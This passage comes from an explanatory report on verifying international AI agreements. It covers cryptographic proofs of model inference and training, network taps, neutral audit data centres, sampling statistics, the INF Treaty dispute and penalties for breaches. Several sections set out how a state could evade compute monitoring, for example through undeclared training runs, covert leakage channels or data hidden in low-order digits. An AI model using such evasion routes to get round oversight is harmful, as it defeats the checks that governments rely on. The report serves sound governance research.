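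Still, this theorem is a small problem for inspections. Many rounds can make the bias tiny. The theorem also assumes that the honest party must end up with a result after the other quits, and that quitting carries no penalty. The states could agree that inspectors will visit both sites if State A stops early, so State A would gain nothing by stopping.

Exchanging secrets is harder, since Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that a fair exchange can't be guaranteed without a third party. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 for networks where messages can take any length of time to arrive, so one party can't tell whether the other has quit or just has a slow connection. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) showed that the conclusion also holds when messages arrive within a known time.

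Two states could partly get around these results by revealing their secrets one bit at a time, so that neither is ever far ahead. But this works only if they have similar computing power, which states in an agreement about AI may not have. A state with 1,000 times its rival's computing power could stop early and find the remaining bits in a day, while its rival would need almost three years.

A more practical alternative is an optimistic design, which involves the third party only if something goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed one for exchanging digital signatures. Roughly, State A sends State B its signature, encrypted so that only the third party can decrypt it, with a proof that the encrypted signature is genuine. State B checks the proof and sends its own signature. If State A then fails to send its signature in readable form, State B gives the third party the encrypted copy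 and its own signature. The third party decrypts State A's signature for State B and passes State B's signature to State A.

This arrangement is attractive to states with secrets because the third party would see nothing in most exchanges. The states would still have to agree on that party beforehand, and they would need it when relations were at their worst. They could divide its key among five bodies so that any three together could open a message. Two dishonest bodies could then neither read the secrets nor block the exchange, but the states would have to agree on five bodies instead of one.

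### The run that nobody declared

For an AI agreement, these theorems matter less than the fact that a proof covers only the data the prover puts into it. A state that declares three training runs and omits a fourth could still give a valid proof that each of the three used between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations. The proof establishes that some records match the published commitments and satisfy the rule, but no calculation on the declared data can show whether other records exist.

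Better mathematics will not close this gap, because even the imagined honest party only calculates with the data it receives and never visits a building to see what is there.

Even a declared computation can be incomplete. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for proving what a model answered, would accept a reply as valid even if the provider had cut it short. His own system avoids this by also proving that the model followed its rule for when to stop. Such a fix is possible only when the designers know what a complete record looks like, and a country has no defined number of training runs in the way that an answer has a defined end.

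Cryptography is more useful when someone other than the declaring state holds a second set of records. If chip makers committed to lists of the chips they had sold to State A, the state could prove that its declaration included every serial number on those lists, without revealing where the chips were. This check would not detect smuggled chips, which would appear in neither the chip makers' lists nor the declaration.

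*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes creating a second record inside the data centre by hashing all traffic into and out of a cluster. This requires hardware that the prover cannot secretly alter.

### What proofs about AI cost

Solberg's system, Sable, proves what a model computed for a given text. So does zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used for comparison. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's score on a test. Two other systems prove steps of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of numbers added to a finished model. Kaizen (2024), whose performance Liang and colleagues report, covers ordinary training.

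| What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inference (zkLLM) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| A sequence of 4,096 tokens (Sable) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| A test score, main operations only | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
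| One step of light fine-tuning | Language model, 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
| One step of ordinary training (Kaizen) | VGG-11, a small image classifier | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes. The tasks differ too much for a direct ranking, but proofs of inference are becoming practical. Sable ran on a single graphics chip, and Solberg puts the cost of the proof in the table at 6.4 cents. That proof is a 135-megabyte file that takes 19 seconds to check on one ordinary processor core.

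Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so he recommends the system for models that are already public. He reports that FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 401 billion parameters, 16 billion of which are used for each token. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100, but by default each proof checks only the one output token that follows a 1,024-token passage.

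A laboratory would also have to change how it runs its models. A proof requires one exact answer, but ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding, and the results can vary slightly with the software and with how many requests the chip handles at once. Sable therefore uses a version of the model that works in whole numbers. This version's first choice for the next token matched the original model's 86% of the time. A laboratory would have to run the whole-number version in place of the original for the proof to cover the computation it performed.

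Proofs of training are much further from being practical. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex than inference. Liang and colleagues say that proving the full process for large language models would take a prohibitive amount of computation. At the faster rate in the table, proving even 10,000 steps of light fine-tuning would take almost two days.

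Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it. If proofs of training had the same overhead, which is an optimistic assumption, the 100,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days would need more than three years to prove it. Proving a random 1% of the steps would take about two weeks. But a state could present the result of weeks of secret training as one ordinary update to the weights, and a 1% sample would miss that false step 99% of the time. The state would therefore also have to prove that no single step had changed the weights by an unusual amount.

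Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model did. Because the developer commits first, it cannot prepare the model for those questions. This could help with an agreement to limit what models can do, though a state could commit to a weak model and keep a stronger one secret. It would not help with an agreement to declare training runs, because a test score does not show how much compute went into the model.

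For now, other ways of checking training look more practical. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) relies on recording network traffic and repeating parts of the declared work, and leaves zero-knowledge proofs for when they become viable.

### How much does a true statement give away?

A zero-knowledge proof limits what a verifier can learn from the proof itself, but the statement it proves may still be revealing, and so may a refusal to prove it. If State A proves every Monday that a cluster is running no large job, then declines one Monday, State B has reason to suspect that a large job is running.

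Daley cites research on minimal disclosure in six bounded verification tasks, which allows engineers to test for leakage so that a government doesn't have to trust that there is none. But a bounded task fixes in advance what the verifier may ask and see, and no agreement can set those limits for a rival's intelligence agencies.

### Which of the four jobs can it do?

Cryptography is best at keeping secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) hopes that new tools will make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The mathematics already exists for data that a state has declared, and the cost for inference is falling to a level that governments could easily afford.

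Cryptography can also take over part of the judging. If a rule requires a committed record to total less than 10^27 operations, a proof settles whether it does, and an evenly split commission cannot deadlock over the question. The states would have to write such rules precisely enough for a computer to apply, and people would still have to judge ambiguous cases.

Cryptographic commitments can show that someone altered a record, and proofs can show that two records agree, but people or instruments must first observe and record what happened.

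Cryptography can do almost nothing to enforce an agreement. A computer program could hold a large deposit from each state and pay it to the other state on proof of a breach. But whoever ran the program would be a third party that both states had to trust, and no plausible deposit would deter a state that expected a decisive lead. The program would also never pay out for an undeclared run that left no record, because the other state could not prove the breach.

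## How could two states check a data centre without trusting a common machine?

Commitments and proofs are only as reliable as the records behind them, and inside a data centre a machine has to make those records. State B may suspect that a machine built by State A leaves things out, while State A may suspect that one built by State B steals secrets. Engineers' two broad answers are to build a machine that both states can examine closely enough to accept, or to have each state use its own machine and check the other's output.

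### From a training run to a verdict

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that relies on shared machines. The goal is a data centre whose owner can keep every computation secret and still prove later exactly which ones took place.

Suppose State A declares a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and State B wants to confirm the figure. The check has five steps:

1. Before the run, State B's inspectors establish which chips the data centre contains and how they connect. Cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering.
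2. During the run, the data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the code, the training data and the resulting weights. State B receives these short strings, and State A keeps the data.
3. After the run, State A sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected. Computers there recalculate the commitments, which reveals whether State A has changed anything.
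4. The same computers run tests that both states have agreed. One might add up the operations, and another might repeat a few stretches of the training to see whether they give the recorded weights.
5. Both states receive the verdict, and the neutral data centre erases State A's data.

The tests use the actual data, whereas power and heat readings give only indirect evidence of what a data centre is doing. State B could therefore learn whether one run started from the weights of another, and so detect a state that had split a large run into two smaller ones.

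Even if all the equipment works, the scheme can only enforce rules that software can apply. Harack and colleagues also doubt that it can cover AI systems that use the internet while they work, as many now do, because data could enter or leave through outside websites.

The verdict comes after training, when a warning is less useful. The data centre could encrypt the new weights with one key from each state, so that State A could not use its model until State B handed over its key. This would suit an agreement that limits training better than one that requires states to declare it, because State B could delay the use of a model that had cost State A a great deal.

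### Should the chip or the network make the record?

The AI chips could produce the commitments in step 2 through confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 already supports. Each chip would sign commitments to all its inputs and outputs. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes a related feature, platform attestation, which lets an outsider confirm that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates.

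The main advantage of confidential computing is that states could adopt it quickly, because many recent chips would need no new parts. But older chips don't support it, and State B would have to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have also published physical attacks on confidential computing. State A owns the building and can reach every machine in it, so Harack and colleagues would have both states inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously.

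The commitments could instead come from devices on the network cables. Each device would save a full copy of the passing data for State A and send commitments to State B. This works with any chip, including old ones and ones whose makers neither state trusts. Chips that work closely together exchange too much data to record it all, so the devices would record only the traffic entering and leaving "pods", groups of dozens to hundreds of chips. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips, so a run on 100,000 chips would fill almost 1,400 racks, and the devices would have to record the traffic between them.

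A recording device doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could make it together in an older chip factory and watch each other do it. Harack and colleagues think such devices might need only several months of focused work, whereas a new feature built into AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of them. The shorter estimate is uncertain because they also say the cost and difficulty of using the devices at scale are unknown.

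Network devices cannot record what happens to data inside a pod. State A might also hide information in the final digits of ordinary numbers, which look like random noise. Harack and colleagues suggest using both methods at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two roots of trust: the chip maker's security and the recording device.

A design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor runs code that contains the agreed rules, so it can enforce them as well as keep records. For example, it could encrypt a model's weights before they leave, or stop the chip from carrying out a prohibited computation. The states would have to trust the processor and the casing, but not the AI chip. A strong enough casing would make outside monitoring unnecessary. Cankaya, however, considers full protection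 against a highly capable state unlikely in the near future, and assumes that guards, cameras and sensors will remain necessary.

### A data centre that neither side controls

The neutral data centre would hold the most sensitive data of both states, so neither could be allowed to control it alone. A third country or an international institution would run it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both states agreed. Each state could station its own guards there, as countries do at their embassies.

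The host country could still seize the building by force. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each state might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the centre without the other's consent. This protects secrets, but it also lets a state that expects an unfavourable verdict stop the test. If State A did so, State B would still have the commitments and could ask State A to submit the same data again. A refusal would be suspicious.

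The country hosting the centre would gain little power, especially if there were several centres in different countries, because closing one would not stop the checks. Larger centres could also carry out the training itself. The data would then not need to be moved, and a state that left the agreement would risk losing some of its chips.

Security is the greatest obstacle. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no robust solution is publicly known, and that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A centre used only for checks could be small and cut off from all outside networks, with couriers delivering the encrypted data and the keys separately. But some information has to leave the building so that each state can know the other has not tampered with the centre. Harack and colleagues think construction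 could begin immediately, but they also think a secure centre may prove infeasible.

### Assessors who can answer only yes or no

When automated tests give unclear results, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors enter the neutral data centre and examine whatever parts of the data State A agreed to show them. Each assessor could then send out one bit per judgment, a yes or no. The signal could be as simple as a flag that both states watch from far outside the building.

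The controlled access has commercial precedents, though the one-bit answer does not. Microsoft and Huawei let government experts examine their source code in secure rooms.

Because an assessor will remember what she saw, the agreement might ban her from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. In an extreme case, she might have to live at an isolated site for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations, but would keep it as an option for a dispute that could otherwise end the agreement. They also doubt that people could add much to automated tests of the largest files, such as a model's weights. A person could much more easily judge a short plan for how a state intends to use a model.

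The one-bit rule limits what an assessor can report, but it does not make her honest. If she comes from State B, State A will worry about what she remembers, and if she comes from State A, State B will worry that her "yes" is false. An assessor from neither state is a trusted third party in the ordinary sense, with strict limits on what she can say.

### Two sets of electronics joined by glass

Naci Cankaya, who works at MIRI, assumes that rival states will never accept the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon. This leaves the chip's layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. For three decades, nuclear arms control researchers tried to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

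In Cankaya's proposal, a working draft that invites corrections, each state relies only on electronics it made itself. The two sets of machines connect through optical parts that contain no logic. One is a splitter, made of two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. Another is an optical diode, which lets light travel in only one direction. Inspectors from both states can examine these parts under a microscope or take samples to a laboratory.

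Suppose someone sends a question to an AI model in State A's data centre. The check works as follows:

1. A splitter on the cable copies the question and the answer to a device that belongs to State B, called a network tap. The tap converts slices of the traffic into short strings with a hash function. It cannot tell where an answer begins or ends.
2. The tap has seen State A's secrets, so State A needs to know exactly what it sends out. Another splitter gives State A a copy of the tap's output. State A calculates the same strings from its own records and compares them.
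3. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. State A's equipment therefore receives the strings and sends them on with its own laser, at randomised times. A further splitter lets State B's device confirm that State A has not altered them.
4. Later, State B chooses some of the strings at random. State A delivers the matching data to an audit room in the same building. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by State A, one by State B and one by a third party.
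5. Each set checks the data against the strings, repeats the computation and tests whether it was allowed. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls this arrangement "watching the watchers". Unlike the Oxford scheme, it never sends secrets out of State A's data centre, even encrypted. The drawback is that every data centre needs its own audit room, though Cankaya thinks three racks of equipment might be enough.

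The third party has a smaller role here than a judge would, because its computers cannot produce a verdict alone, although any of the three parties can block one. State B could program its computers to disagree whenever they found a particular secret, and each disagreement would leak one bit. The states would therefore have to agree in advance on how many disagreements they would tolerate before investigating.

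Recomputation, or repeating a computation, is useful only if an honest repeat gives the recorded result. State A would have to record the type of chip, the software, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together, so that others could reproduce the rounding in its calculations. Cankaya reports reproducing the arithmetic exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models.

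The audit room also needs fast AI chips, which State B may not trust. A simple computer that State B trusts would give these chips the inputs but not the result State A claims, so a sabotaged chip could not just repeat that result.

State A might try to get information past the taps by radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers can keep these hidden channels below the kilobit-per-second range, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out, but State A could send almost two million words of text a day. The defence could therefore keep a secretly trained model in the building, but State A could still use it there and smuggle out the answers. The audit room needs far stricter protection, since even a few leaked bits about State A's secrets could matter.

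### What can 300 checks rule out?

Nobody could repeat every computation in a large data centre, so State B would check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the logged traffic is bad, meaning it comes from prohibited or falsely described work. One random check misses the bad traffic with probability 1 − p, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, 300 checks all miss it with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so State B would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If it finds none, it can be about 95% confident that less than about 1% of the traffic is bad.

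The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. State B would need 3,000 checks to bring the limit down to 0.1%, whether the site handled a million requests a day or a billion. But the calculation assumes that a check always detects a violation when there is one in the request it examines. If checks detected only half of these violations, 300 clean results would establish a limit of 2%.

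Small violations can easily escape.

| What State A does | Chance that 300 checks find it |
|---|---|
| Bad traffic makes up 1% of the log | 95% |
| Bad traffic makes up 0.1% of the log | 26% |
| One item in a million is bad | 0.03% |
| The work runs on a machine that no tap records | 0% |

A single answer could be a serious violation, for example by explaining how to make a biological weapon. To have a 95% chance of finding that answer among a million, State B would have to check 950,000 of them.

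A large training run is a better target, because it occupies many chips for a long time. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 0.8% of the yearly capacity of a million H100s. If State B picked a chip and a moment at random for each check, and could always establish what that chip was doing, about 380 checks spread over the year would have a 95% chance of catching the run. Sampling the traffic log is less reliable, because a training run may send little out of the data centre until it is finished and so could make up much less than 0.8% of the traffic. The states would do better to sample the chips' time and require State A to account for what each selected chip was doing at the selected moment.

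The last row of the table is a different problem because an unlogged machine leaves nothing to sample. At a known site, inspectors can count the machines and trace the cables. They can also fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for random pieces of it back, to check that no room remains for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's fast memory and hours for its disks. None of these methods would find a data centre that State A had never declared.

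### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They think a full version of any one layer might eventually be enough on its own, but they would not rely on only one.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
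| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did, and secure computers check whether declared work adds up to it | Fit existing chips | Technical problems remain unsolved |
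| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | May need no cooperation | Outsiders find the evidence hard to check |

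If the six layers failed independently and each caught 40% of violations, together they would catch 95%, just enough to deter the state in the earlier example that hoped for a decisive lead.

The layers can easily lose their independence. A secret data centre full of untracked chips with no working security features would escape all three technical layers at once. The other three would have a combined 78% chance of detecting it, but they could also fail together if the state chose a small, loyal staff and kept them isolated. At a declared site, the technical layers might all depend on the same guards, who could let someone tamper with every device in one night.

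The sensor layer would also have to be accurate. If the power readings left 8% of a year's work unexplained at a site with 100,000 H100s, State B could not rule out an undeclared 29-day run.

More detailed readings would help State B but could expose secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when confidential computing protects it. Averages over longer periods are safer. Readings can also reveal a data centre's location. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces might put verified data centres in shipping containers and move them to secret places. State B could then set off a small tremor and work out where a container was from when the container's sensors recorded the vibration.

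Baker and colleagues think states could set up the staff-based verification layers with relatively little preparation, but expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. An early agreement would therefore depend most on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective these would be.

### Who made the chip, the tap and the test?

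Each safeguard raises the question of who checks the safeguard, and the answers differ for chips, taps and tests.

Chips are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The states could destroy a random sample, as nuclear inspectors might do with information barriers, but Baker and colleagues say that checking a scan of a chip against its published design is still unsolved. Chipmakers would also have to reveal designs that are among their most valuable secrets.

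A tap can be much simpler because it only has to copy data and calculate short strings. Each state might install one, with a third from another supplier. An alarm would sound if the strings differed, so a false record would require a flaw in all three or control over all three. The same principle protects Cankaya's audit room, but only if the computers have different weaknesses. If they shared a supplier or much of their software, one flaw could defeat them all. State A could also secretly build a copy of the whole system and practise attacking it for years.

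A subtler problem is that State B could present a test as measuring the size of a training run when its answer reveals something else about the model. State A can prevent this by reading the code before it runs. But State B wants to keep some test material secret, because State A could otherwise prepare its model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest that State A could run its own tests on the hidden material. State B would then want to inspect those tests, and so on.

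They hope this mutual checking will be enough to show that every tool does what its owner claims. They also recommend publishing as much of the system as possible and paying outsiders to find flaws. Both measures would make deception harder but would not prove it impossible. Baker and colleagues also warn that State A might design code and data that look correct whenever someone repeats part of a computation, and that nobody yet has reliable tests for this.

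Every state therefore has to trust something without checking it further. In the Oxford scheme, it trusts hardware that both states have inspected, and a hidden flaw might work against either of them. In Cankaya's, it trusts its own electronics, a few pieces of glass, and the guards who stop anyone from bypassing this equipment. A government already relies on its own engineers for its weapons and codes, so it would probably find the second arrangement easier to accept. However, it would have to build the equipment itself, which is easier for the United States and China than for a smaller country that wanted to join.

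### What have engineers tested so far?

The technology is still at an early stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley, California, where about 40 people mostly agreed on the outline of a minimum system. The prover would declare its work, and the verifier would check it with devices added to the data centre and a separate computing cluster that could send out very little data. Participants thought they could build small but realistic demonstrations from parts already on sale.

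Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers while allowing for small differences in rounding. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which makes the test more credible than a company's own demonstration.

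The article gives no results from either pilot. One rack is also far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and the owner of a friendly research cluster is not trying to deceive a foreign government. Audits would have to continue for years while staff replaced broken chips and updated software, and each repair might give someone a chance to tamper.

According to Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, hashing network traffic helps show that a cluster's records are complete. Recomputation shows only that the recorded work is what the prover says it is, so a successful pilot of recomputation alone would give little evidence about undeclared work on the same rack.

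DiFR verifies inference, but an agreement to declare large training runs depends on checking training, which is harder. A few hundred chips inside one boundary can do all the work of answering questions, and mostly text crosses that boundary. Training may involve every chip in the building, so either the boundary would have to surround the whole cluster or the taps would have to sit on the much busier links inside it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps on these inner links would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, and would probably have to record random samples instead of everything.

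Repeating parts of the training would also be slow. Suppose the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s consists of 500,000 steps, each lasting five seconds. A single rack of 72 such chips would need almost two hours to repeat one step, even if its memory could hold the model, and 24 days to repeat 300. State A would also have to supply the exact weights from just before each of those steps. If only one step in the run were false, 300 checks would have just a 0.06% chance of including it.

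Both governments would have to believe the results of any tests. In an account of the workshop, Cankaya reported that almost nobody in mainland China was working on verification for AI treaties, although Chinese and Western scholars have since published their joint paper on the subject. Amodo's article mentions no Chinese partner in either pilot. If Chinese engineers had no part in the tests, their government would probably want to repeat them on equipment it had chosen.

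## Who decides that the agreement was broken, and what follows?

Suppose the monitoring equipment works and an alarm sounds at one of State A's data centres. State A insists that the alarm is a mistake. The two states must decide whether there was a breach and, if so, State B needs a response that leaves State A worse off for cheating. No court can rule unless both states accept its jurisdiction, so the rivals usually have to handle both the decision and the response themselves.

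### What does an alarm prove?

An accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms if few of the sites tested are breaking the agreement. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 suspected sites, of which 5% are hiding undeclared training runs. If the test catches 90% of the violating sites and wrongly flags 10% of the compliant ones, it will flag 45 violating sites and 95 compliant ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
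|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheating sites** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Honest sites** | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 140 sites the test flags (about 32%) are cheating, so a state that punished every flagged site would punish an innocent one in about two cases out of three. A clean result is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged sites (0.6%) are cheating.

Testing the flagged sites again helps. If each test's errors are independent, 81% of the sites that fail a second test are guilty, as are 97% of those that also fail a third. But errors often repeat. An honest but unusual computation that set off the first alarm would probably set off the next two.

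The conclusion also depends on how much cheating people expected beforehand. If State B had expected cheating at 30% of the sites, one flag should raise its estimate for that site to 79%. If an ally of State A had expected 1%, the same flag should raise its estimate only to 8%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the assessment of such evidence as subjective and inseparable from its political setting. A judge cannot remove these differences, but two states that have agreed to accept a ruling can act on it even if they still disagree about how likely cheating is.

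### A missile and no arbiter

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed a state to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. According to a US press statement from late 2018, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as lawful on its own, so the American case depended on showing that both kinds of test used the same missile. A state that trained two models below the threshold and then combined them would raise a similar problem.

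The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a six-year dispute. The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014, without naming the missile or publishing evidence. Russia denied any violation. Coats claimed that Russia's requests for more information were attempts to learn how the United States had detected the missile. An accuser can therefore also face the transparency-security tradeoff, because evidence that would convince others may expose an intelligence source.

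In late 2017 the United States published the missile's Russian name. Russia then admitted the missile existed but claimed it could not reach a banned range, and said a test at maximum range had covered less than 480 kilometres. According to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018), Russia also complained about American armed drones, target missiles used in missile defence tests, and land-based Mk 41 launchers, which it said could fire cruise missiles.

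The treaty provided a forum, the Special Verification Commission, but its only members were the parties. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 but settled nothing. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but NATO governments sent nobody, and nobody could tell from a canister how far a missile had flown. Both states suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it ended six months later. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

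An arbiter with access to both states' test records could have settled the central question of whether the two sets of flights used the same missile. That might not have saved the treaty. Coats thought Russia probably wanted to be free of the limits, and President Trump also complained that China had never been bound by them. But the breach itself did not have to end the treaty. In early 2017 James Mattis, the incoming US defence secretary, said the breach would not give Russia a significant military advantage. He was more worried that an unanswered violation would erode other arms control agreements.

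### After detection, what?

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh what it gains by cheating. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", an article published in 1961. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) compares the article's argument with the events of the following forty years.

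Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He also expected the injured state to hesitate, since it might not want to risk more promising policies to answer a violation that had already succeeded. He divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. They deter poorly because a violator gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off than without the agreement if it is caught. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. But they require the injured state to spend more on its own defence and accept a greater risk of an arms race, which Iklé called a double sacrifice.

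If an AI agreement simply lapsed after a breach, the remedy would be restorative. The prospect of losing the agreement would deter a state that valued it, but not one that signed to slow its rival down while secretly training a model.

Several weapons treaties leave the most serious cases to the UN Security Council. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself.

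The Council has also struggled when the accused had no veto. Roberts describes how its permanent members agreed in 1991 that Iraq must disarm, then split as some came to value trade in Iraqi oil more than disarmament. He found few cases of a determined violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. Middle Eastern states also showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

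Governments could also dispute the evidence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, and its failure to prove this made many US allies doubt later American claims. Roberts adds that these governments often found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to pay for sanctions. An impartial finding would at least make that excuse harder to use.

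### What can an injured state do by itself?

State B's simplest response is to match the breach. If State A carries out an undeclared training run, State B stops declaring its own. International law generally lets a state suspend a bilateral treaty after a serious breach by the other party, and State B can do so alone. But matching is a restorative response, so it has the weakness Iklé described. It also works badly after a false alarm, because State B would be responding to a breach that never happened, and State A would see an unprovoked violation and match it.

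State B can also withdraw, but that may give the violator what it wanted. When the INF Treaty ended, Russia could keep the 9M729 openly. A long notice period prevents a state from leaving suddenly to start a large training run, but it also binds the victim of a breach to an agreement that its rival is ignoring. The United States dealt with this by suspending its INF obligations on the same day that it gave six months' notice.

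Trade penalties can make a state that cheats lose more than the agreement itself. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that Robert Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries would also require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could put strong pressure on a small country, but less on the United States or China, whose markets other states cannot easily give up.

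A penalty that a state already suffers cannot deter it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so it could threaten China with the loss of those chips only if it first agreed to sell them. The agreement might therefore have to relax the controls somewhat, although China would keep any chips delivered before a breach.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a state that seeks dangerous technology. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so the example is not very encouraging. Sanctions have sometimes worked better as a threat. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited the threat of sanctions with helping to bring about its 1994 agreement to freeze its nuclear programme.

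State B could also respond to an alarm by demanding more inspection. This suits weak evidence, because it does little harm to an honest state and a further test can raise a 32% suspicion to 81%. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, sets out such a procedure. The accused state must answer a complaint within five days. If a council of member states then approves an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors.

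A state could invent suspicions to see its rival's secrets. The draft limits this risk by allowing no more than 20 such inspections a year in any one country. Graduated inspection is also no further help once the inspectors have confirmed a breach or the host has refused to let them in.

### Chips as a pledge

A state can make its promise more believable by arranging to lose something valuable if it cheats. For example, two AI powers could put many of their chips in data centres in neutral countries, use them remotely, and agree that either state would lose access if it broke the agreement.

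A pledge worth K to its owner would lower the detection threshold from g/(g + L) to g/(g + L + K), where g is the gain from cheating and L is the loss without a pledge. For the state that hoped for a decisive lead, with g at 94 and L at 6, a pledge worth 50 would lower the threshold from 94% to 63%.

The pledge would have to be very large. If a state with a million H100s moved 900,000 of them abroad, the pledged chips would be worth about $28 billion at the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16. The state could still use the 100,000 chips left at home to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. It would then have only a tenth of its chips to exploit the new model, and this might deter it more than losing the $28 billion. The pledge would also lose value as the chips aged, so each state would have to keep adding new ones.

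Somebody would still have to decide when a state had forfeited its chips. If the host country decided, each rival would try to influence it, and the larger the pledge, the harder they would try. A rule that the chips run only while both states consent would avoid this, because State B could withdraw its consent without proving anything to the host.

### Licences with two signatures

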